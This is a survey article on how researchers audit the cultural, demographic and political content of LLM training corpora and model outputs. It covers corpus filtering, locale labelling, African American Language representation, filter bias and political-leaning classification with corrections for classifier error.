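# Auditing the social and cultural content of AI training text and model outputs

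## What a pretraining corpus is and what an audit looks for

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a collection of mostly human writing that now runs to trillions of words. The corpus contains recipes, court opinions and software manuals. It also contains the writers' prejudices and political views, and many assumptions so common that the writers left them unstated. An audit systematically measures this social and cultural content, either in the corpus or in a model's output, by a stated method.

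Researchers audit training text and model outputs for two reasons. First, people take advice from chatbots, so a slant in the answers may reach many readers. Second, and more speculatively, if a model has absorbed what millions of people wrote, its output might be evidence of what they think, or of what earlier generations thought. Using a model as evidence requires a more rigorous method than checking it for slant, because a person's opinion passes through several steps before it appears in a model's output, and each step can change it.

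### From web crawl to chatbot

Most pretraining text comes from the web, usually from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Much of the raw text is low quality, including menus, spam, pages of symbols, and the same article copied across dozens of sites, so developers discard most of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this filtering in unusual detail. The models it covers come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle.

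The team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filters removed pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or repeated phrases, and pages that a language detector did not recognise as English. This left 38.8 billion documents. The team then removed exact copies, near-copies and boilerplate, leaving 9.7 billion, or about one in 26 of the documents crawled.

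Next they decided the proportions. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and ranked them within each topic by a quality score, which measures whether a page resembles chatbot conversations, instruction data and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, more than it resembles ordinary web text. They then trained many very small models on different blends of topics to predict which blend would do best on test tasks. The chosen blend contains far more science and software than the web does. They repeated high-scoring pages up to seven times and dropped low-scoring ones, so an auditor who counts each page once is measuring a different text from the one the model was trained on. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Web pages supplied 76% of them, academic PDFs 14%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

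In pretraining, the model assigns a probability *p* to every token that might come next at each position in this text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to minimize the average of −log *p* for the token that actually came next. That average is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, regardless of whether the text is true or fair. If nine in ten sentences that open with "The nurse said that" went on with "she", a perfectly fitted model would give "she" a probability of 0.9.

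Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet learned to act as an assistant. The term is now used more loosely. Ettinger and colleagues follow the main run with another 100 billion curated tokens, in a phase they call midtraining, and much of that text is synthetic problems, question-and-answer pairs and sample instructions. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, lists synthetic data among the model's four main data sources. Base models trained only on text that people wrote are probably becoming hard to find, which makes it harder to treat a base model as a record of human writing.

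Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically show it example answers to imitate, then pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and finally let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that pass a check. Post-training uses a small share of the total computing. For Olmo 3, training the base model used more than 90%. But post-training determines much of what an auditor cares about, such as whether the model gives an opinion on abortion when asked or declines to.

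### Open corpora and closed ones

Research on corpus content relies heavily on five collections that anyone can download. The oldest is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes it as 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. The Pile (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) is 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including biomedical papers, court opinions, film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. CulturaX (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) merges two earlier crawl collections into 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, and more than half of its text is in languages other than English. *Dolma* (2024) presents three trillion tokens of English from web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books and social media. *The FineWeb Datasets*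 (2024) describes FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and FineWeb-Edu, a smaller selection of educational pages.

Developers reuse these collections, so an audit of one is also relevant to models created after the collection's release. For example, *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports a training run that took part of its text from FineWeb-Edu.

To find out what a model learned from a corpus, researchers need a fully open model, in which both the model and its training text are public. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built 16 models for this purpose. They trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. For each version of the Pile, they trained all eight models on the same text in the same order. They also saved 154 checkpoints of each model, so a researcher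 who finds an association in a model can look up what text it had been trained on by the time the association appeared.

Pythia is now dated, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) notes that its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. Olmicro applies Pythia's approach to five newer small models, with 1,707 checkpoints between them. The third generation of Ai2's larger OLMo models (now written Olmo) goes up to 32 billion parameters, and the release also includes the post-training data. Pythia has only base models, so it can't be used to study how an assistant acquired its way of responding to people.

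Many other downloadable models are only open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the parameters but not the training text. Developers of most commercial chatbots publish neither. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues called the training sets of leading models "closely guarded secrets", and that is unlikely to change soon, since competitors and copyright plaintiffs would both like to see them. Outsiders therefore learn about them indirectly. Biderman and colleagues got Jurassic-1, a commercial model, to reproduce pieces of its training data, discovered that it had been trained on the Pile, and confirmed this privately with its makers. More often, researchers audit an open corpus made from the same crawls and assume that the private one resembles it, or they question the model and infer from its answers what it was trained on. Neither method reveals the company's own filters, text purchases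 or post-training, any of which could explain what the researchers find.

### Stereotypes, stances and normalised views

A stereotype is a belief about a group that people apply to its members without knowing anything else about them. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a test question in which two women, Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh, are at a courthouse for a hearing, and the reader has to say which of them abstains from drugs. The story gives no evidence either way, so anyone who picks a name is relying on what the name suggests. Auditors often look for stereotypes with an association test, which measures how closely a text or a model ties a group to an attribute, such as a job or a crime, without asking for an opinion. They also measure regard, which is whether a text describes a group positively, neutrally or negatively. A stereotype can carry positive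 regard, as in the claim that Asian pupils are good at mathematics.

A stance is support for, or opposition to, a policy or claim. Sahu and colleagues reproduce a message from a chatbot user who hated the vote for Brexit and has always felt European. A news item that gives the referendum result has the same topic but no stance, and a method that only counts words about Brexit will treat the two texts alike.

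Normalised views are harder to catch because the writer relies on them without stating them. The sentence "My husband is babysitting the kids tonight" assumes that looking after the children is ordinarily the mother's job, since nobody speaks of a mother babysitting her own. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) borrows a milder example from earlier work, in which the word "bird" brings to mind a robin or a sparrow in a test, but a turkey at an American Thanksgiving dinner. The closest established term is common ground, which *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) explains as the knowledge and assumptions that people within a culture share. Because so much of it goes unsaid, auditors look at defaults, which are the details a writer or model fills in when a prompt leaves them open. If a prompt asks for a story about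 a surgeon and specifies nothing else, the sex given to the surgeon is a default.

Whether a belief counts as a stance or a normalised view depends on the time and place. Women's right to vote was contested in Britain in 1900, but a British novelist writing today takes no side by having a female character vote.

### From what people think to what a model outputs

All the evidence in this field concerns part of a chain that runs from what people think to what they write, what enters the corpus, what the model learns, and what it outputs. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer as a sign of public opinion is relying on every step in that chain.

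Opinion surveys come closest to measuring people's views directly, although some respondents give the answer they think is respectable. Researchers still use surveys as the external standard for attitudes, and census records for facts such as how many nurses are men.

What people write is an unrepresentative sample of what they think. One reason is reporting bias, the gap between how often something is true or believed and how often people write it down. Another, which Zhou and colleagues point to, is that writing about a group can record beliefs about it rather than what its members do. A Midwesterner who writes "pop" for a fizzy drink gives evidence of how Midwesterners talk, but a writer who remarks that Midwesterners say "pop" gives evidence of what people believe about them. Zhou and colleagues argue that programs which mine the web for statements about groups collect these beliefs,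 or stereotypes, and pick up actual practice only by accident. To examine the step from thought to writing, researchers compare word associations in text with surveys and census records. They also compare real people's survey answers with those of simulated respondents, which are models instructed to answer as a person of a given description.

Filters, topic weights and repeated pages then give the corpus different proportions from the writing it was drawn from. This step is the easiest to inspect if the corpus is open. Auditors count how many documents come from each source and run classifiers over the contents.

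Training also introduces its own distortion. Models learn frequent patterns more readily than rare ones, so a view that only a small community expresses may leave hardly a trace. Researchers also tend to claim more about cause at this stage than the evidence supports. Finding the same slant in the corpus and the model shows only that the two go together. Retraining is a better test. Biderman and colleagues returned Pythia models to a late point in training and reran the rest, the last 7% in one version and the last 21% in another, on text in which they had made most masculine pronouns feminine. If the rerun changes nothing else, any difference between the original and retrained models must come from the pronouns. Historical models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, extend this approach by replacing the whole corpus.

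Post-training and the wording of a question both affect how much of what a model has learned appears in its output. Sahu and colleagues argue that post-training narrows the range of cultural material that the model acquired in pretraining. A model may also have learned a stereotype that never appears in its answers to direct questions. Researchers therefore supplement survey questions with stories, open questions and association tests. When they have access to both the base model and the assistant, they also put the same questions to both.

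### Which "culture"?

Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found none that explicitly defined culture. Instead, each paper's choice of dataset in effect defined it. Some datasets tested knowledge of food and drink, while others asked about values. Two years later, *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) still described the field's use of the term as broad and often inconsistent.

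AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, sort working definitions of culture into four types. Culture may mean facts and customs that a person can know, such as dishes and holidays; values, the moral and political attitudes that surveys record; or the social norms and meanings that people act out in a particular situation, such as the proper way to refuse an invitation. In research on bias, it means group labels and the stereotypes attached to them. They object that lists of facts treat culture as static, that averaged survey answers hide disagreement within a group, and that bias tests often compare two identities without accounting for where the categories came from.

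Depending on how they define culture, one auditor could find a lot of it in a text and another could find none, and both would be right by their own definition. For example, in a blog post about a wedding in Lagos, an auditor of facts and customs would record the jollof rice and the guests' matching fabric. An auditor of values would look for a view on whether the couple needed their parents' consent, and might well find none. An auditor of norms would note who had to greet whom first, and an auditor of group labels would check whether the writer calls the groom's Yoruba relatives loud.

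Even researchers who use the same classification scheme sometimes apply it differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues classify NormAd, a set of questions about everyday etiquette in 75 countries, as a test of values. Sahu and colleagues adopt their four-part scheme but classify NormAd as a test of culture as people act it out.

An auditor also has to specify whose culture they are examining. Most of the papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues surveyed used a region, a language or both as a proxy for culture, although Arabic is used in some twenty countries and Nigeria alone has hundreds of languages. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) instead uses locales, which pair a language with a region, such as Arabic in Egypt. It infers each page's region from its web address and treats the result as weak evidence. A page of Egyptian recipes in Arabic may be on a French server under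 a .com address, which doesn't show where the writer lives.

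## Counting whose writing is in the corpus

The most direct way to find out whose writing a model learned from is to count how much of the training corpus each group of people wrote. But the text runs to terabytes and few pages state who wrote them, so researchers have to infer a writer's country or community from clues such as a web address or wording.

### Searching a corpus and counting what it holds

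In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a search tool and a counting tool and ran them on ten corpora, including C4 and the Pile. For each word, the search tool stores a list of the documents that contain it, so it can find them without reading the whole corpus. The counting tool does read the whole corpus, splitting the work among many processors and adding up their results. When a tally would not fit in memory, such as a count of every ten-word sequence, the counting tool turns each sequence into a short code and counts the codes. These counts are slightly inexact because two sequences occasionally get the same code.

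*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus of 46 human languages and 13 programming languages that was used to train the open model BLOOM. An exact search finds every occurrence of a string, including its capitals and punctuation. A fuzzy search ranks 128-word snippets by how well their words match the query, so it also finds passages with slightly different wording. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a newer exact-search tool. Its index is a compressed form of the text from which the program can also rebuild the original passages, so much larger corpora can be searched on ordinary machines.

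A raw count from such a tool can mislead. Piktus and colleagues found 231 references in ROOTS to the death of Queen Elizabeth, but they concern Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. The abbreviation "LLM" means "large language model" in the corpus's academic papers, but mostly a law degree or a limited liability company in one of its web collections. Earlier research had found that OpenAI's GPT-3 tended to continue the words "Two Muslims walked into" with violence. When Piktus and colleagues searched ROOTS for that exact phrase, they found papers about this problem. A search for "Two Muslims" alone returned many passages about violence or terrorism in the same web collection, and more varied ones in Wikipedia and scientific papers. A count of hits alone would not separate research on prejudice from prejudiced text.

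Duplicates distort counts too. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, are duplicates. In the web collection OSCAR, a single login notice appears 1.8 million times. Results also depend on whether documents or tokens are counted. The longest document in the Pile is a 28-million-token encyclopedia of the social and behavioural sciences, and a document count weights it the same as a 20-token settings file from a video game.

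Even an accurate count of a phrase doesn't establish that a model learned it. ROOTS has at least 47 sources for the "To be or not to be" speech from *Hamlet* and at least seven for a less famous passage from *Macbeth*. Piktus and colleagues report that BLOOM completes the *Hamlet* speech correctly but gets the *Macbeth* passage wrong.

### Assigning pages to countries

A word search finds text about Egypt more easily than text by Egyptians. To estimate where pages come from, Elazar and colleagues located the servers behind 100,000 web addresses from each of five corpora. Most were in the United States, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries. But websites often rent servers abroad, so server location is a rough guide at best. Domain endings are not much better, since between 60% and 78% of the documents in these corpora come from addresses ending in .com, which doesn't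 identify a country.

FineWeb-CLaR, released in September 2026, is the largest attempt so far to do this properly. Al Ghussin and colleagues first built a lookup table of websites and their likely countries. They sampled pages from the Common Crawl archives and looked for clues to each page's country, such as a country domain like .de, a section of the site called /uk/, or a language tag in the page's code. Each clue adds weighted votes for a country. A country domain confirmed by two language tags adds 3 votes, a country domain without any tags adds 2, and a section name alone adds 1.5. A site's label counts as high-confidence if the leading country has at least 20 votes, at least 90% of the total, and support from three or more separate crawls. The finished table has 1,335,000 entries.

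They then used a program to try to assign a region to every page of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages, without reading the page itself. The program first looks for an explicit setting in the address, such as "country=ca". If there is none, it looks up the site in the table, and as a last resort it uses looser hints or the country ending. It ignores endings such as .tv and .ai, which officially belong to Tuvalu and Anguilla but which sites everywhere use. The program assigned a region to 7.9 billion of the 30.9 billion documents (25.61%).

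No verified labels exist for 30.9 billion web pages, so Al Ghussin and colleagues compared their labels with two other imperfect signals: the server's country and the locale declared in the page's code. They took 1,000 addresses at each confidence level.

| How the label compares | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence | Not in the lookup table (hint or country ending only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
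| Matches declared locale | 41.4% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 17.1% |
| Matches server country | 21.9% | 19.8% | 17.1% | 37.8% |
| All three signals differ | 14.4% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 33.2% |
| All three signals agree | 9.1% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 9.3% |

Labels with higher confidence match the declared locale more often, which suggests that the confidence levels are informative. But even high-confidence labels match it less than half the time. Some of these mismatches probably occur because the declared locale is wrong, since many sites leave a default such as American English in their code, but nobody knows how many mismatches this explains.

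The missing labels are a bigger problem for estimating a country's share of the corpus. Suppose country *i* has *nᵢ* pages and the method labels a fraction *rᵢ* of them. Its share of the labelled pages is then *nᵢrᵢ* / Σ*nⱼrⱼ*, while its true share is *nᵢ* / Σ*nⱼ*. The two are equal for every country only if the method labels the same fraction of each country's pages. It doesn't, because a German business usually has a .de address and an American one usually has a .com. If a corpus consisted of 100 German pages and 100 American ones, and the method labelled 60 of the German pages and 10 of the American ones, Germany's share would appear to be 86% instead of 50%.

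The actual rates differ by about this much between languages. Al Ghussin and colleagues also give totals for two smaller versions of the data, which differ from the full one only in how much English they contain. Subtracting one version from another shows that about 19% of English pages received a label, compared with at least 57% of pages in other languages. The largest locale is English in Britain, with 1.33 billion documents, although the United States has about five times as many people. Those documents make up 17% of the labelled pages and 4% of all pages, but neither is a sound estimate of how much of the corpus British people wrote.

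Some of the labels are also odd. Among pages assigned to Middle Africa, where French is the most common official language, English pages outnumber those in the region's non-English main languages by more than ten to one. One possible reason is that for years anyone in the world could register a free web address under the country endings of Gabon, the Central African Republic and Equatorial Guinea.

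### Sorting topics into cultural categories

A region label doesn't show what a page is about, so Al Ghussin and colleagues also grouped the pages by topic. They kept locales with at least 500 usable documents and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, which left 5,954 locales in 297 languages. A language model turned each document into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar numbers for documents with similar content. A second program then grouped each locale's documents into up to 200 topics, and the team merged topics that were nearly identical. They did this separately for each locale so that American web pages would not determine the topics for Malawi. This produced 801,344 topics, or about 135 per locale.

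The program then placed each topic in one of 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, norms and morals, dialects, or relationships, by comparing the topic's average list of numbers with the list for a written description of each category. If *s*(*c*) is the similarity between the topic and category *c*, the category receives the probability exp(*s*(*c*)/0.05) / Σ exp(*s*(*k*)/0.05), where the sum runs over all 14 categories. If a topic were equally similar to every category, each would receive 1/14, or about 0.07. The top category received 0.12 on average, so the method barely distinguished between them. The team had planned to have a language model check only the doubtful cases, but 99.97% of the topics were doubtful. The language model changed the category for 7% of them.

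Two people then categorised 100 topics without seeing the program's choices. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled on a common answer for 85 topics, and the final automatic label matched it for 19 of those. Some of the published examples suggest that the topics were hard to categorise. The program filed American politics under demographics and restaurant dining under concepts, but the right categories for these are unclear.

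Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore call these results exploratory. To test which ones held up, they randomly reassigned topics 1,000 times, at the error rate implied by the human check. One finding that held up is that pages from places that share a language cover different topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mix of categories differs by 0.079 between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic pages, compared with typically about 0.0005 between random halves of one locale's pages. So a benchmark for "Arabic culture" probably fits some Arab countries better than others.

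Even this comparison reflects differences between websites more than differences between peoples. In 34% of locales, more than half of the documents come from a single website. In 83 locales, every document comes from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm that publishes machine translations.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

Region labels cannot identify a community within a country. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for one such community by its language, African American Language (AAL). AAL is a variety of English that many African Americans speak, and it has its own grammatical rules. For example, "He be driving" means he drives habitually. The researchers contrast AAL with White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans and common on Wikipedia.

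Deas and colleagues ran a classifier over 12 mostly English corpora, using samples for the four largest, and counted the documents for which African American Language (AAL) was the most likely label. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which they treated as a baseline because it keeps only educational pages. Among the other corpora, it ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a later and much less filtered collection. Even the highest share is only about one document in 550, and they conclude that AAL is underrepresented relative to the US population, of which Black Americans make up about an eighth. That comparison probably overstates the gap, because the corpora draw on the whole English-speaking web and because people who speak AAL at home write many of their emails, essays and reports in standard English.

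Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics then read 1,054 of the documents that the classifier had picked out of C4. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave an AAL probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those with a probability above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The classifier was trained on tweets, and it seems to select texts with vocabulary common in AAL even when they lack its grammar. The true share of AAL in C4 may therefore be less than half of the measured 0.07%, unless the classifier also misses a lot of AAL.

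Much of the text that did have AAL features was a poor sample of how people talk. The readers thought 51% of it was unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of that did not look human-written, and the rest included posts from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the documents the classifier had picked out of C4 shared eight-token sequences with hip hop lyrics, which have their own conventions. The readers also rated 29% of the AAL texts as inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. These last two figures deserve little weight because the readers' agreement was only 0.19 on the first question and −0.02, no better than chance, on the second.

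### Whose text the filters remove

Part of the shortage arises after the crawl. To clean their data, C4's makers discarded every page that contained a word from a blocklist of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues examined the discarded text in 2021 and found that the blocklist disproportionately removed writing by and about minorities. *Data Caricatures* reports that the blocklist cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8%, while the number of documents classified as AAL fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. The mix of dialect features also changed. Sentences without "is" or "are", such as "He running", had been the most common feature but became much rarer.

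Developers have since moved from word lists to trained classifiers, which can have a similar effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, credit Lucy and colleagues (2024) with showing that language filters also have cultural biases. A filter meant to keep English can exclude writing in non-standard varieties of it.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of AAL and White Mainstream English documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the AAL documents. However, they chose the documents with the same classifier, keeping only those with a probability of 0.8 or more, and their own readers had found AAL in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. Some of the filters may therefore have been correctly removing lists of search terms. This fits the results of a second test, on text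 that was certainly AAL, in which 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of ordinary conversation above both tweets and song lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so lenient filters alone would not bring much everyday AAL into a corpus.

Stranisci and Hardmeier instead measured which people a corpus mentions. They took pages from an August 2024 crawl, found people's names in them, and matched the names to a database that records gender and origin. Each of their five samples had about 128,000 mentions. They then applied seven filters that developers have used or described, and counted the mentions the filters removed.

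The filters that target offensive content removed few mentions of people, but in most cases they removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. The blocklist behind C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries, or from minorities with roots there, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Sexual vocabulary explains much of this difference. The most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude", and pornographic actor was the occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women. The phrase "married to" was among the five most frequent matches for a second word list, which targets hate speech.

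Quality filters had the opposite effect, and a much larger one. Of the two tested, one used Wikipedia as its standard of good text and the other used pages that Reddit users had recommended. The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering systematically increases the underrepresentation of women, but their numbers support this only for filters aimed at offensive content. Women account for 21.5% of mentions in the unfiltered pages, 21.2% after C4's blocklist, and 24.7% after the Reddit-based filter. Applying both the blocklist and the Reddit-based filter would probably raise women's share of mentions somewhat. These figures don't measure how many of the remaining pages women wrote.

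Quality filters are also a poor way to remove offensive text. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences, but 69% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

### Cultural content from pretraining to post-training

Developers continue to select text after pretraining. Sahu and colleagues had a language model tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets to measure the cultural narrowing they attribute to post-training. The model recorded whether each item had cultural content, using the four-part scheme of AlKhamissi and colleagues plus a general category for things like food and holidays. It also recorded which place the content was about. Cultural content appeared in 65% of documents in a sample of the web corpus CulturaX, 12% of items in Dolci Instruct, a set of example instructions for training assistants, and 0.8% of items in OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning problems.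 Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline, but the share was 18% in UltraFeedback, a set of prompts for preference training, which normally comes after instruction training.

These percentages are less directly comparable than they appear. The model tagged entire documents for CulturaX but only the user's prompt for the later datasets, and a long document has more chances to mention a festival or a politician than a one-line request does. Sahu and colleagues also took the same number of documents from every CulturaX language except English, so 65% is not the share in the corpus as a whole. They left coding and tool-use tasks out of Dolci Instruct, which raises its share.

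They attribute the decline largely to a change of subject, since 89% of the reasoning data and 42% of the instruction data is mathematics. The change of subject explains only part of the decline. If the instruction data had the same mix of subjects as the CulturaX sample, its cultural share would rise from 12% to about 26%. Even within the humanities and arts, the share falls from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in the instruction data.

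The tags are uncertain. Three people tagged a subset in each of seven languages or scripts, and Sahu and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect. For the cultural tags, it ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, with English at 0.32. The model's agreement with the majority of the three ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. Even many tagging errors would not erase a gap as wide as the one between 65% and 0.8%, but they might erase the one between 12% and 18%.

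The place tags are more reliable, with agreement above 0.7 in six of the seven cases, and they show how unevenly the documents in a language cover the countries that use it. Among the cultural documents in Portuguese that mention a place, 74% are about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. For Spanish, Spain leads with 32%, ahead of Mexico with 13%, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. India is the most frequent place in CulturaX overall. That may be partly because India has many languages and each language contributed 10,000 documents.

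Sahu and colleagues also tested whether the tags are useful in training. They first trained Tiny Aya Global, a finished small assistant, further on only the cultural 15% of a multilingual instruction set. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on NormAd, the etiquette test, and fell by 0.8 on a test of everyday knowledge about different countries and by 5 on mathematics. In a second experiment, they trained the base model on the whole instruction set, with the tags attached to the examples as labels. Compared with the same training without labels, accuracy rose by 8 points on NormAd and by 6 on a test of stereotypes, but fell by 1 on everyday knowledge. The labels also named the subject, task, language and place of each example, so the experiment cannot show that the cultural tags caused the gains.

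### What developers must disclose in the EU

All of these counts depend on open data. In their survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers increasingly don't disclose their filters or describe them in only a sentence or two. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the template that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a provider states the types of data and their approximate size, names the large public datasets it used, and lists the web domains from which it scraped the most text, generally the top 10%. An outsider can learn from this list that a newspaper's website was a source, but has no text to search and so cannot count dialects or measure what the filters removed.

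## Classifying what the corpus says about politics and people

A web address may show where a page comes from, but researchers need the page's text to tell whether it argues for lower taxes or expresses contempt for immigrants. Because a corpus has billions of pages, they use a classifier for most of the reading. They draw a random sample of documents, have the classifier label each one, check some of its labels against labels from people, and use the results to estimate what share of the whole corpus falls into each category. The classifier is now often a language model that follows written instructions.

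If a classifier labels 4% of a random sample of 200,000 documents as left-leaning, the share in the whole corpus is very probably within 0.1 percentage points of that, provided the labels are right. Most of the uncertainty comes from the classifier's mistakes, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the error they cause.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

*What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit of political leaning so far. The September 2025 version covered the training data of Ai2's Olmo 2. The team has since redone the audit on Olmo 3, sampling the main pretraining corpus (Dolma 3), the midtraining text (Dolmino 3), the example answers used in post-training, and the pairs of better and worse answers. They also added Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, and Falcon 2, which was trained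 largely on a filtered web corpus called RefinedWeb.

They drew the pretraining samples with reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through a corpus of unknown size. The program keeps the first *N* documents. After that, when it reaches document *i*, it adds that document to the sample with probability *N*/*i* and, if it does, removes a random one. This gives every document in the corpus the same chance of being in the sample. The main Olmo 2 sample had 299,915 documents. The team left out code and non-English text.

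Two open language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, neutral or right. They were instructed to consider the text's vocabulary, its agreement with Democratic or Republican positions, and whether it covered only one side of an issue. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the document received the left or right label. If they chose opposite sides, the document received Gemma's label.

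The instructions may also cause errors. They list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one, but "estate tax" is also the tax's legal name, so it appears in lawyers' advice on inheritance. The neutral label covers everything without an evident lean, from chemistry papers to centrist editorials, as well as texts that take a normalised view for granted.

Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on American news articles that two experts had graded from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), with a third person settling disagreements. Of the articles the classifier labelled left-leaning, 83% had the same human label (its precision). It found 59% of the articles that people had labelled left-leaning (its recall). For right-leaning articles, precision was 80% and recall was 75%.

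In Dolma 3, the classifier labelled 3.84% of documents left and 2.17% right, a ratio of 1.77. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The left-to-right ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pretraining and midtraining text, 4.47 in the preference pairs and 6.29 in the example answers. Political documents made up about 2.5% of the post-training data, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining corpora, but as a group they leaned further left.

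Refusals may explain part of that one-sidedness. One of the most common topics in the politically labelled example answers has the keywords "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respect", which suggests an assistant declining an offensive request. A classifier that detects progressive vocabulary could easily label a polite refusal to write a racist joke as left-leaning.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents share many topics, including the federal government, climate change and relations with China. Racial and sexual minorities and affordable housing come up more in left-leaning documents, while taxation, Christianity and gun laws come up more in right-leaning ones. In Olmo 2's main corpus, the largest blog platforms supplied 17% of the right-leaning documents and 12% of the left-leaning ones, while leading news outlets supplied 7% and 11%, respectively. A quality filter that prefers professional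 writing might therefore remove a larger share of right-leaning text, even if its makers never thought about politics. However, Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering has only a limited effect on a corpus's overall leaning.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Ceron and colleagues warn that their classifier often mistakes left-leaning documents for neutral ones, so they may have underestimated the left-leaning share. Its test results suggest a simple correction. The classifier labeled 3.84% of Dolma 3 as left-leaning. If 83% of those labels are correct, the left-leaning documents it found make up 3.84% × 0.83 = 3.19% of the corpus. If it found only 59% of all left-leaning documents, their true share is 3.19% / 0.59 = 5.4%. The same calculation for right-leaning documents, with 80% of labels correct and 75% of documents found, gives 2.17% × 0.80 / 0.75 = 2.3%. The ratio of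 left-leaning to right-leaning documents rises from 1.77 to about 2.3.

This correction is unreliable because precision measured on news articles doesn't carry over to a web corpus. Precision depends on the share of neutral documents, since some of them get mislabeled. Neutral articles made up 39% of the news test set, but the classifier labeled about 94% of Dolma 3 neutral. If it wrongly labels 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning, that adds almost one percentage point to the left-leaning share, or about a quarter of the reported 3.84%.

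Nobody has measured how often the classifier mislabels neutral documents in a pretraining corpus. In the news test, it assigned a side to 14% of the neutral articles. The rate in Dolma 3 must be much lower, since mislabelling 14% of its neutral documents would mark 13% of the corpus as political, and the classifier labelled only 6% as political in total. A lower rate makes sense, because the neutral documents in these corpora include a lot of programming help, arithmetic and medical research, which are easier to recognise as unpolitical than a balanced report on Congress. Ceron and colleagues also tested the classifier on documents from a pretraining corpus, but they used only ones that people had judged to be left or right, so that test didn't measure how often it mislabels neutral ones.

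A better correction includes the false-positive rate. Let *θ* be the true share of left-leaning documents, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of all other documents that the classifier wrongly labels left-leaning. The measured share is then *m* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*), which gives *θ* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in model outputs, uses the formula under the name "adjusted count".

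The table applies the formula to Dolma 3, with the recall from the news test and a range of assumed false-positive rates.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Left-leaning share | Right-leaning share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for both | 6.5% | 2.9% | 2.2 |
| 1% for both | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
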